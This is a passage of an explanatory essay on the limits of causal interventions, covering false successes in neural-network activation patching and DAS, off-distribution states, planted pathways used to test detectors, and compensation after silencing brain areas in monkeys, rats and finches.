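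The researchers nevertheless trained DAS to find a variable in Pythia-1B that would make the verb depend on the subject's gender. An ordinary rotation had some effect. When they also let the search stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions, patching from a sentence about a woman to one about a man reliably made a plural verb more likely.

One diagonal of the two-dimensional space separated sentences about men from sentences about women, and moving along the other changed the verb. The map had linked the two diagonals, so a difference in gender pushed the state towards a different verb. When the researchers trained the same kind of map on a real dependency, between a subject's number and its verb, the model's ordinary states already lay in the regions that produced the right verbs.

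Sutter and colleagues call the false variable a parasite feature. Unlike the dormant pathways in GPT-2, it can involve only directions that are normally active and that the network uses. For example, a model can use a gender direction to choose between "he" and "she", and another direction to choose between "is" and "are". It would then be false to claim that the gender direction controls the choice between "is" and "are".

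They also proved that such maps exist under fairly general conditions. One direction must cleanly separate two groups of inputs, and another must steer the output. The groups must be far enough apart relative to the spread within each. An invertible linear map can then connect the two directions, even if they are at right angles and concern unrelated properties. A similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

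The same problem can affect a more plausible claim than the one about gender and verbs. Earlier methods had failed to locate a carried digit in Llama-3.1-8B when it added two-digit numbers. With the more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found a variable that seemed to represent it. For example, they could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81 by patching in the variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry.

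They then removed the two dimensions from the model's state. Its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this test alone does not prove that Llama never uses the variable. But they could also train maps that used the presence of a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carried digit would not do. The result also fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that the same model adds by tracking remainders.

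### States that ordinary inputs never produce

In the dog example, the patched state (0.5, 0.5) is off-distribution, because b is 0 for every ordinary picture. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that patching often creates such states. Suppose a network's ordinary states fill a circle of radius 1, and the researcher copies the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Unless the region of ordinary states is a box aligned with the axes, copying single coordinates between enough pairs of inputs will eventually produce a state outside it.

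Leaving the region is sometimes harmless. If the change lies entirely in directions that the next layer doesn't use, that layer's output stays the same. Or the next layer might use only the sign of an activation, so changing the activation from 2 to 5 makes no difference, even if 5 never normally occurs alongside the other activations.

The paper also gives an example of a harmful case. A small network sorts states of four activations into two classes. Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One neuron in the next layer adds the first two activations, subtracts the last two and passes on the result only if it is positive. For the four ordinary states, the results are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the neuron is silent for all of them.

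To turn B into A, a researcher might add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the normally silent neuron now receives 0.5. The network answers "A" entirely because of this neuron. For ordinary members of class A, two other neurons produce that answer, and both remain silent here. The intervention therefore succeeds without showing how the network normally recognises class A.

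Whether such a change is harmful depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to make the network answer "A" may not care which neuron produces that answer, but the activity could still have side effects. In a slightly larger version of the network, the same patch produces "A" in some contexts, but in others it produces a third answer, "C", which the network would not normally give there. Researchers who tested only the first contexts would miss this.

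The paper tries to reduce the risk by training DAS to keep patched states close to ordinary ones. For each patch, it averages ordinary states in which the high-level variables have the intended values, and penalises distance from that average. In a language model with seven billion weights, a small penalty brought patched states closer to ordinary ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. However, a patch that is closer to ordinary states can still use pathways the network never normally uses.

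### Planting a hidden pathway

Researchers rarely know which successful patches work for the wrong reason, so methods for detecting them are hard to check. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could become active when a patch pushed the model into an unusual state. After each successful patch, they switched the pathways off. If the answer changed back, the patch had succeeded for the wrong reason.

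The experiments covered two decisions, whether a verb should be singular or plural and whether a pronoun should be "he" or "she". Each detection method's score was how often it ranked a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

One obvious way to detect a false success is to measure how far the patched state lies from the nearest ordinary states. Two versions of this method scored no higher than 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task they scored only 0.21 to 0.46, so they tended to rank genuine successes as more suspicious than false ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can activate a planted pathway, while a genuine change of answer often requires a larger one.

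Examining later layers worked better. The researchers reran each patched model while preventing later neurons from leaving the range they normally occupy when the model gives that answer. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the answer disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal ranges. The scores are high partly because the test is designed to detect this kind of activity.

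A harder version of the pathway kept every neuron within its normal range, so only the combination of values was unusual. On the three larger models, the test's scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Comparing the whole combination with similar ordinary combinations raised most of these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, but the score for the pronoun task in Qwen remained at 0.48, no better than guessing.

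DAS was particularly likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models whose pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5 per cent, though DAS then had slightly fewer successes. On the verb task, where GPT-2's own signal was strong, DAS seldom used the planted pathways in that model, but it used them much more often in larger models.

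Planted pathways show that false successes can happen, but not how often they happen in unaltered models. Liu and Chen found that in unaltered models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches of the usual kinds relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is fairly reassuring, because the same check had caught at least 80 per cent of false successes from the more visible planted pathways. But it had caught at most 2.6 per cent of false successes in which only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

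They also found some suspicious successes in Qwen. When they barred DAS from using either the best direction it had already found or the main direction in which the states varied, it rarely succeeded on the verb task, and 49 of its 154 successes relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. Without a planted pathway to switch off, they could not confirm that these 49 successes were false.

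### Patterns of firing that never normally occur

Electrical stimulation can also put a brain into an off-distribution state. Neurons in a circuit influence one another and share inputs, so only some combinations of firing rates occur during a task. A current makes many neurons near the electrode fire together, whether or not they normally do so. Jazayeri and Afraz call the combinations that normally occur the intrinsic manifold. They compare random stimulation to studying a clock by moving the atoms of a cogwheel separately, when turning the whole cogwheel would be more useful.

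On this view, the experiments on MT worked because the firing rates of neurons in a column normally rise and fall together, so exciting the whole column produces a fairly natural pattern. The current also affected choices, decision times and confidence the way real motion does, which makes it less likely that it worked through an unrelated route.

Stimulating V1 produces a less natural pattern of activity. People report an unfamiliar flash of light, but a strong enough current makes an animal look towards the place in its visual field that corresponds to the stimulated site. Unnatural activity can therefore guide an eye movement, and an experimenter who measured only that movement would not know how strange the stimulus looked. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the retina at about the scale of a single cone, one of the cells that respond to coloured light. People saw a wide range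 of colours, including some they had never experienced. Jazayeri and Afraz suggest that if scientists had begun studying colour vision by stimulating cones at random, they might not have discovered that it depends on three types of cone.

An experimenter may also have randomised a variable other than the one in the claim. Suppose the experimenter randomises when light excites neurons in area A that send signals to area B, and both B's activity and the animal's behaviour change. The experiment shows that stimulating these neurons affects both, but not that B's activity affects the behaviour, because A might influence the behaviour by another route.

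The same problem can arise within one area, because stimulated neurons affect others through their connections. Jazayeri and Afraz distinguish these secondary effects from off-target effects, in which the current directly excites something the experimenter did not mean to stimulate, such as nerve fibres passing the electrode. In either case, the experimenter might attribute a content to the wrong neurons.

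More selective stimulation can help. Jazayeri and Afraz describe an experiment in which rats had to tell sounds apart. Disturbing the whole auditory cortex made the rats worse at the task. Stimulating only the neurons that send signals from the auditory cortex to the striatum shifted the rats' choices in the direction predicted by the frequencies those neurons were tuned to.

Even if an intervention produced a natural pattern in the chosen neurons, the activity of the brain as a whole would be unnatural, because the other neurons would not have changed with it. Any intervention breaks some of the normal relationships between variables, but experimenters can ask whether the broken relationships might explain the result.

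### A map that fits any algorithm

A researcher can also get a false success by allowing too much freedom in how network states map to the high-level model's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must produce different states in every layer, and every possible answer must be reachable from every layer. The network must also have enough room to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order.

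The network that adds three numbers shows roughly how such a map could work. Suppose we want to prove that a layer contains S, the sum of the first two numbers. The map can describe each state by the value of S and a label for the whole input. The state for [1, 3, 5] becomes (4, "1, 3, 5"), and the state for [4, 5, 6] becomes (9, "4, 5, 6"). If we replace the first state's value of S with the second's, we get (9, "1, 3, 5"), which no ordinary input produces. The map can therefore assign this combination to any unused state that makes the network answer 14, the answer the algorithm predicts.

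We could do the same for every other pair of inputs, so the map would work like a lookup table. Interchange intervention accuracy would be 100 per cent even if the network never calculated S. The network must still solve the task in this construction, because when both inputs have the same value of S, the interchange changes nothing and the network's ordinary answer must be right.

In practice, researchers have to learn the map from a limited number of examples, and the theorem does not guarantee that they can. Sutter and colleagues therefore replaced the rotation in DAS with a small reversible neural network. They applied it to language models that had random weights and could not complete the sentences about two names. They tested the hypothesis that the model stores the order in which the names appear. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on examples that the search had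 not used.

Even the flexible maps did not fit every hypothesis. In a network trained on the same–different puzzle, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, or chance, for the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first item. Further tests suggested that the network's states contained the identity but that the map was not powerful enough to extract it. A failure with one kind of map therefore does not show that a more powerful map would fail too.

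### Rocks, walls and computer programs

Philosophers had faced a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical object run a program. An early answer was that its physical states must correspond to the program's states and change in the same order. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, by this standard, every ordinary physical object runs every program of a simple kind. Suppose a program passes through states A, B and A, while a rock passes through three slightly different physical states. If we call the rock's first and third states "A" and its second "B", the rock has apparently run the program. John Searle similarly argued that, on such a view, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

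A common reply is that a program also determines what would happen in other circumstances. The labels for the rock describe only what it did, not what it would have done from another starting state. According to Geiger and colleagues, David Chalmers proposed a stronger requirement, that the object must divide into suitable parts whose causal relations to one another match those in the program.

The 2025 theorem shows that causal tests alone do not remove the problem, because its maps, unlike the labels for the rock, give the right answer after interventions. The theorem covers only interventions that use values arising from actual inputs, but those are the ones researchers normally perform. The maps can also mix all the neurons in a layer, so a variable need not correspond to a separate physical part.

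Requiring each variable to have its own neurons would rule out such maps, but it would also rule out many plausible representations. Geiger and colleagues note that what a state represents depends partly on which algorithm the system runs. Rules that are too loose in matching algorithms to systems may therefore also allow too many claims about representation.

### Restricting the map and testing new predictions

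One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in ordinary DAS. Sutter and colleagues' experiment on a Pythia model with 410 million weights shows why this helps. The most flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything. The linear map fitted almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

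The restriction assumes that networks store their variables in linear form, but there is evidence that they do not always. In the last hidden layer of the same–different network, for example, linear maps became much less accurate while flexible ones remained nearly perfect. The flexible maps might have recovered information stored in a more complicated form or done part of the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be. Researchers have long faced the same problem when choosing how powerful a decoder to use.

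Parasite features show that even a linear map can be too flexible. Researchers can check for this by running the same search on an untrained network or on a claim they know to be false. If the search scores nearly as well on either one, a high score for the original claim is weak evidence. They can also remove the supposed variable and see whether performance falls, although the network may compensate.

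Geiger and colleagues recommend judging proposed algorithms by how well they generalise and predict. Testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough, because both the random language models and the parasite features passed that test. The prediction should concern something the search was not trained to produce. It can sometimes concern the model's ordinary behaviour. For example, if the subject's gender controlled the verb, Pythia would write "The woman next to the counter are" without any patch.

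That check cannot expose a false claim about a carried digit, because column addition and Llama's own method give the same answers to ordinary problems. A model's mistakes can be more informative. Huang and colleagues used variables found by interventions to predict which unfamiliar questions a model would answer correctly, and there is no obvious reason why a map that had only learned to produce the right answers after patches would predict this well.

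## What follows when an intervention changes nothing?

While a monkey judges which way a pattern is moving, the firing of many neurons in area LIP rises or falls like a running total of the evidence. Katz, Yates and colleagues silenced these neurons, and the monkeys judged motion about as well as before (*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, 2016).

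The researchers first measured how closely each neuron's firing tracked the monkey's choices across repeats of the same stimulus. On their scale, 0.5 means no relation and 1 means that the firing predicts every choice. Neurons in LIP averaged 0.70, and those in the motion area MT averaged 0.54. From the recordings alone, one might expect LIP to matter more for the decision.

They then injected the drug muscimol and used electrodes to confirm that it had silenced the neurons. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5 per cent. It recovered when they moved the stimulus to an unaffected part of the visual field, so the drug had not just made the monkeys drowsy. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7 per cent, which could easily be chance, and the monkeys showed no bias towards either answer.

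The injections into LIP did affect another task. When the monkeys could look towards either of two remembered targets for the same reward, they chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area 8.9 per cent less often. The drug was therefore working, so the lack of an effect on motion judgements needs another explanation.

### Unused or replaced

LIP might receive only a copy of a decision that other areas make. Stimulating LIP biased monkeys' choices in an earlier experiment, but Katz and colleagues point out that the current can also excite connected areas. Alternatively, LIP might normally contribute to the decision, with other areas taking over when it is inactivated.

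Katz and colleagues looked for signs that other areas were gradually compensating for the silenced LIP. If they were, the monkeys should have done badly at first and then improved, but no such change appeared within or across sessions. In six more sessions, the researchers put both targets on the side served by the silenced LIP to limit help from the other half of the brain, and performance still did not clearly change. These checks cannot rule out that another area carried the same information all along and so needed no time to take over.

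Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP. Two of their monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys at first got about 60 per cent of trials right when the correct target was on the affected side and 80 to 100 per cent when it was on the other side.

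This bias had almost disappeared after about 500 trials, although the neurons remained silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also shrank over later sessions. Two monkeys still preferred a treat on the unaffected side at the end of the experiment, so the compensation was specific to the trained task.

Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that Katz's injections left many of the relevant neurons active, which would make the effect weaker and the compensation faster. They also suggest that Katz's stimulus was so conspicuous that the monkeys had little need to add up evidence over time. The second suggestion is less convincing because Katz and colleagues also found no impairment in a few sessions with ordinary moving dots.

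The larger injections mainly produced a bias and had no consistent effect on sensitivity. Jeurissen and colleagues compare this to a change in how likely or valuable one answer seems beforehand. The bias is roughly the opposite of the head start that stimulating LIP seemed to give. LIP therefore probably affects these decisions, but a monkey can soon manage without much of it. It remains uncertain whether LIP itself adds up the evidence.

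### Compensation within a third of a second

Few researchers doubt that area MT contributes to judgements of motion, so experiments there can test how far a null result can mislead. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Christopher Fetsch's group used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons with similar tuning. Over the first 500 trials of the longer sessions, suppression had the same effect on choices as removing 3.5 percentage points of motion in the neurons' preferred direction. Later in those sessions the effect was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero, although the light suppressed the neurons at least as strongly as before.

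The effect also depended on how long the dots were visible. Within the first 500 trials, it was 4.7 points for displays shorter than about 350 milliseconds and 0.6 for longer ones. Short and long trials came in random order, so the monkeys could not have known in advance which would be long, and the light suppressed early activity equally in both. Something must therefore have corrected the decision while the dots were still moving.

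The researchers speculate that later areas detect the suppressed signal as abnormal and switch to other sources of information within a few tenths of a second. Learning from rewards is an unlikely explanation, because the monkeys earned about 4 per cent more rewards on trials with the light than without it. The group had earlier tested electrical stimulation in one of the same monkeys, and its effects did not fade during a session. Someone who had suppressed MT only during long displays would have seen almost no effect and might have concluded that these neurons play no part in the task.

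### When sudden silencing exaggerates an area's role

An intervention can also disrupt a behaviour that does not depend on the targeted area. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements. When the researchers injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, these sequences broke down. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of the five, and ten days afterwards that rat performed its sequence as well as before the damage, without any practice in between.

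They found the same pattern in zebra finches. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the area whose chain of activity helps to time the song. When the researchers put muscimol in Nif, adult birds produced something like the babbling of young birds. The same dose just outside Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the babbling was not caused by the drug spreading to HVC. But when the researchers destroyed Nif instead, the birds sang almost normally as soon as they resumed singing two days later.

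To find out what happened during those two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. HVC's activity dropped at once, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song returned to normal by the second day, and HVC's pattern of activity did so by the third.

A computer model of the chain in HVC suggests why. Each model neuron needs input from both the previous neuron and Nif to reach its firing threshold. Without Nif, many neurons don't reach it, and the sequence slows down or stops early. If the neurons then become easier to excite, the sequence runs to the end again. Real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more often just after the damage, and both problems later disappeared.

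Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if suddenly silencing it stops a behaviour even though it supplies no information the behaviour needs. An instructive area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif seems to be permissive for these adult songs, although young birds need it to learn a song by imitation. Newsome's group had declined to infer MT's role from an injury alone because MT might also have been only permissive.

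Sustained silencing can help separate the two roles. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, used light to silence area V1 in mice that were detecting faint visual stimuli. The mice did far worse at first but recovered while V1 remained silent. V1 may only have been keeping other circuits in working order, or other circuits may have taken over a job that V1 normally does. Otchy's rats and birds had no chance to practise, so they are less likely to have learned a new way to perform.

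### Necessary and sufficient under what conditions?

Steffen Wolff and Bence Ölveczky, who both worked on the experiments with rats and finches, reviewed these problems in 2018 in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*. They conclude that a sudden (acute) manipulation can exaggerate an area's role by disturbing the circuits connected to it, while permanent (chronic) damage can hide that role by giving the brain time to reorganise. Using both on the same behaviour is therefore more informative than using either alone.

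The two kinds of error also make it risky to call an area "necessary" without saying what else was intact. *Methods matter*, a guide to these techniques, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that produce rapid eye movements. Permanently destroying either area disrupts these movements only for a while, but destroying both causes a lasting deficit, so each is necessary only when the other is gone.

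Claims of sufficiency need the same qualification. Electrical stimulation of either area makes the eyes move, but only if the brainstem circuits are working. An article in The Transmitter adds that the state of other regions can change the result. For example, a different social setting might change the state of a region connected to the lateral septum, and activating the septum might then affect behaviour differently. A claim that an area is necessary or sufficient should therefore specify the task, the state of the rest of the brain and how long the intervention lasted.

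### Backup heads and counterweights

Artificial networks do not heal or learn during an experiment that leaves their weights alone, but removing a component can still have surprisingly little effect. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences about John and Mary. When they removed the name movers, the attention heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that had contributed little began to do the same job. They called these heads backup name movers.

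In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect when language models recalled facts. When they removed one attention layer, a later one compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that might be expected to cause such compensation because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. They also found that late MLP layers normally reduce the score of the most likely next word.

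That second finding suggests an explanation that needs no backup system. Suppose an early neuron adds 6 to the logit difference, and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 2. Removing the early neuron also removes the later neuron's subtraction, so the logit difference falls by only 4. The later neuron appears to have repaired some of the damage, although it still follows the same rule.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this explanation in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons on a scale λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their ordinary values, at λ = −1 they have the values from the opposite statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between. A later neuron's contribution to the original verdict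 should then be

E = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the early signal and γ is a fixed number. If own is 0 and γ is −2, the later neuron contributes −2 on an ordinary run, 0 when the signal is missing and +2 when the signal is reversed. In the reversed case it defends the original verdict, as a backup would. But a true backup would stay at its resting value until the signal fell below some level, so its contribution would not follow a straight line.

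Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at three values of λ and used them to predict the contributions at two others. The typical error was 9 per cent of a contribution's range. Of 81 later neurons and similar components, 68 responded reliably to the early signal, and 52 of these opposed it. The researchers had selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

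Counterweights may not explain every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten heads from a small Pythia model one at a time. These heads retrieve information from earlier in the text. As they were removed, heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, much as counterweights would. But some backup heads contributed more only when the retrieval heads were fully removed. Cutting just the direct connections from the retrieval heads to these backups did not have this effect, so it must have involved other routes through the network.

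To identify the components that compensate, researchers need a second intervention. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes a set of heads S, then repeats the run while holding another head, u, at a fixed value so that it cannot respond to the removal. The repair due to u is

performance without S − performance without S and with u frozen

If the logit difference is 3 without the heads in S and 1 when u is also frozen, then u's response added 2 to the difference. Removing u from an intact network might have had no effect, because the heads in S would still have been raising the logit difference.

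### What patching one site at a time can miss

Even if every single patch has a clear effect, the results may not predict what happens when two components change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* explains the problem with two connected sites, A and B. Suppose their values are a and b, both 0 on the clean run, and the network normally computes b as 2a. Two researchers propose different rules for the output. One says that it is a + b, and the other adds an interaction term:

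a + b + a(b − 2a)

If we patch A alone, B recomputes to 2a, so the bracket is zero. If we patch B alone, a stays at 0, so the whole term is zero again. Patching only one variable therefore can't distinguish the two rules, however many values we try.

| What we set | a | b | Output without interaction | Output with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
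| B to 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A to 1 and B to 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| A to 1, with B held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The number of possible hidden interactions grows quickly with the number of sites. A general polynomial with terms up to the third power has 10 coefficients for two sites. If the connections between sites are linear, single patches fix 7 independent combinations of these coefficients and leave 30 per cent untested. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and single patches fix 16 combinations, leaving 71.4 per cent untested.

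To examine connections in real networks, the researchers recorded 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, each with a pair of attention layers, and summarised each layer's output as one number. B's values scattered around the line, so single patches could in principle detect every interaction they considered. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction term that the connection predicted was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when the researchers patched both sites together than when they patched only one. These figures measure how visible such an interaction would be if the network had one, not whether it has one.

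To look for an actual interaction, the researchers returned to the circuit for names. They chose pairs in which an earlier head steers a name mover away from the repeated name, and asked whether the name mover's effect on the output stays the same when the earlier head changes. If Y(u, v) is the logit difference with the earlier head set to u and the name mover set to v, and 0 stands for a head's clean output, the change in the name mover's effect is

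T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

In the example with A and B, T is (6 − 1) − (5 − 0) = 0 without the interaction and (9 − (−1)) − (5 − 0) = 5 with it. Ordinary single patches never measure Y(u, v) or Y(u, 0), because the name mover recomputes when only the earlier head is changed.

In the median run, the root mean square of T over 256 combinations of states was 2.62 per cent of the name mover's typical effect. The largest value within a run was typically 17.4 per cent, so some departures were much larger than the average. On 24 new prompts, T again stayed below the limits the researchers had set in advance. They still call the result exploratory because T in the control heads was mostly too small to distinguish from rounding error, so they could not reliably compare the two groups of heads.

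The two heads' outputs therefore add almost independently, at least in these tests. But the test holds the name mover's output fixed, so it excludes the main way the earlier head is thought to work, which is by changing where the name mover attends. T could be small even if that effect is strong.

The researchers also tried to predict T from the results of single patches, using a formula with interaction terms fitted to those results. The formula's typical error was 7.45 logits, whereas assuming that T was zero gave an error of 0.010. Measuring T directly took only two extra runs for each combination of states.
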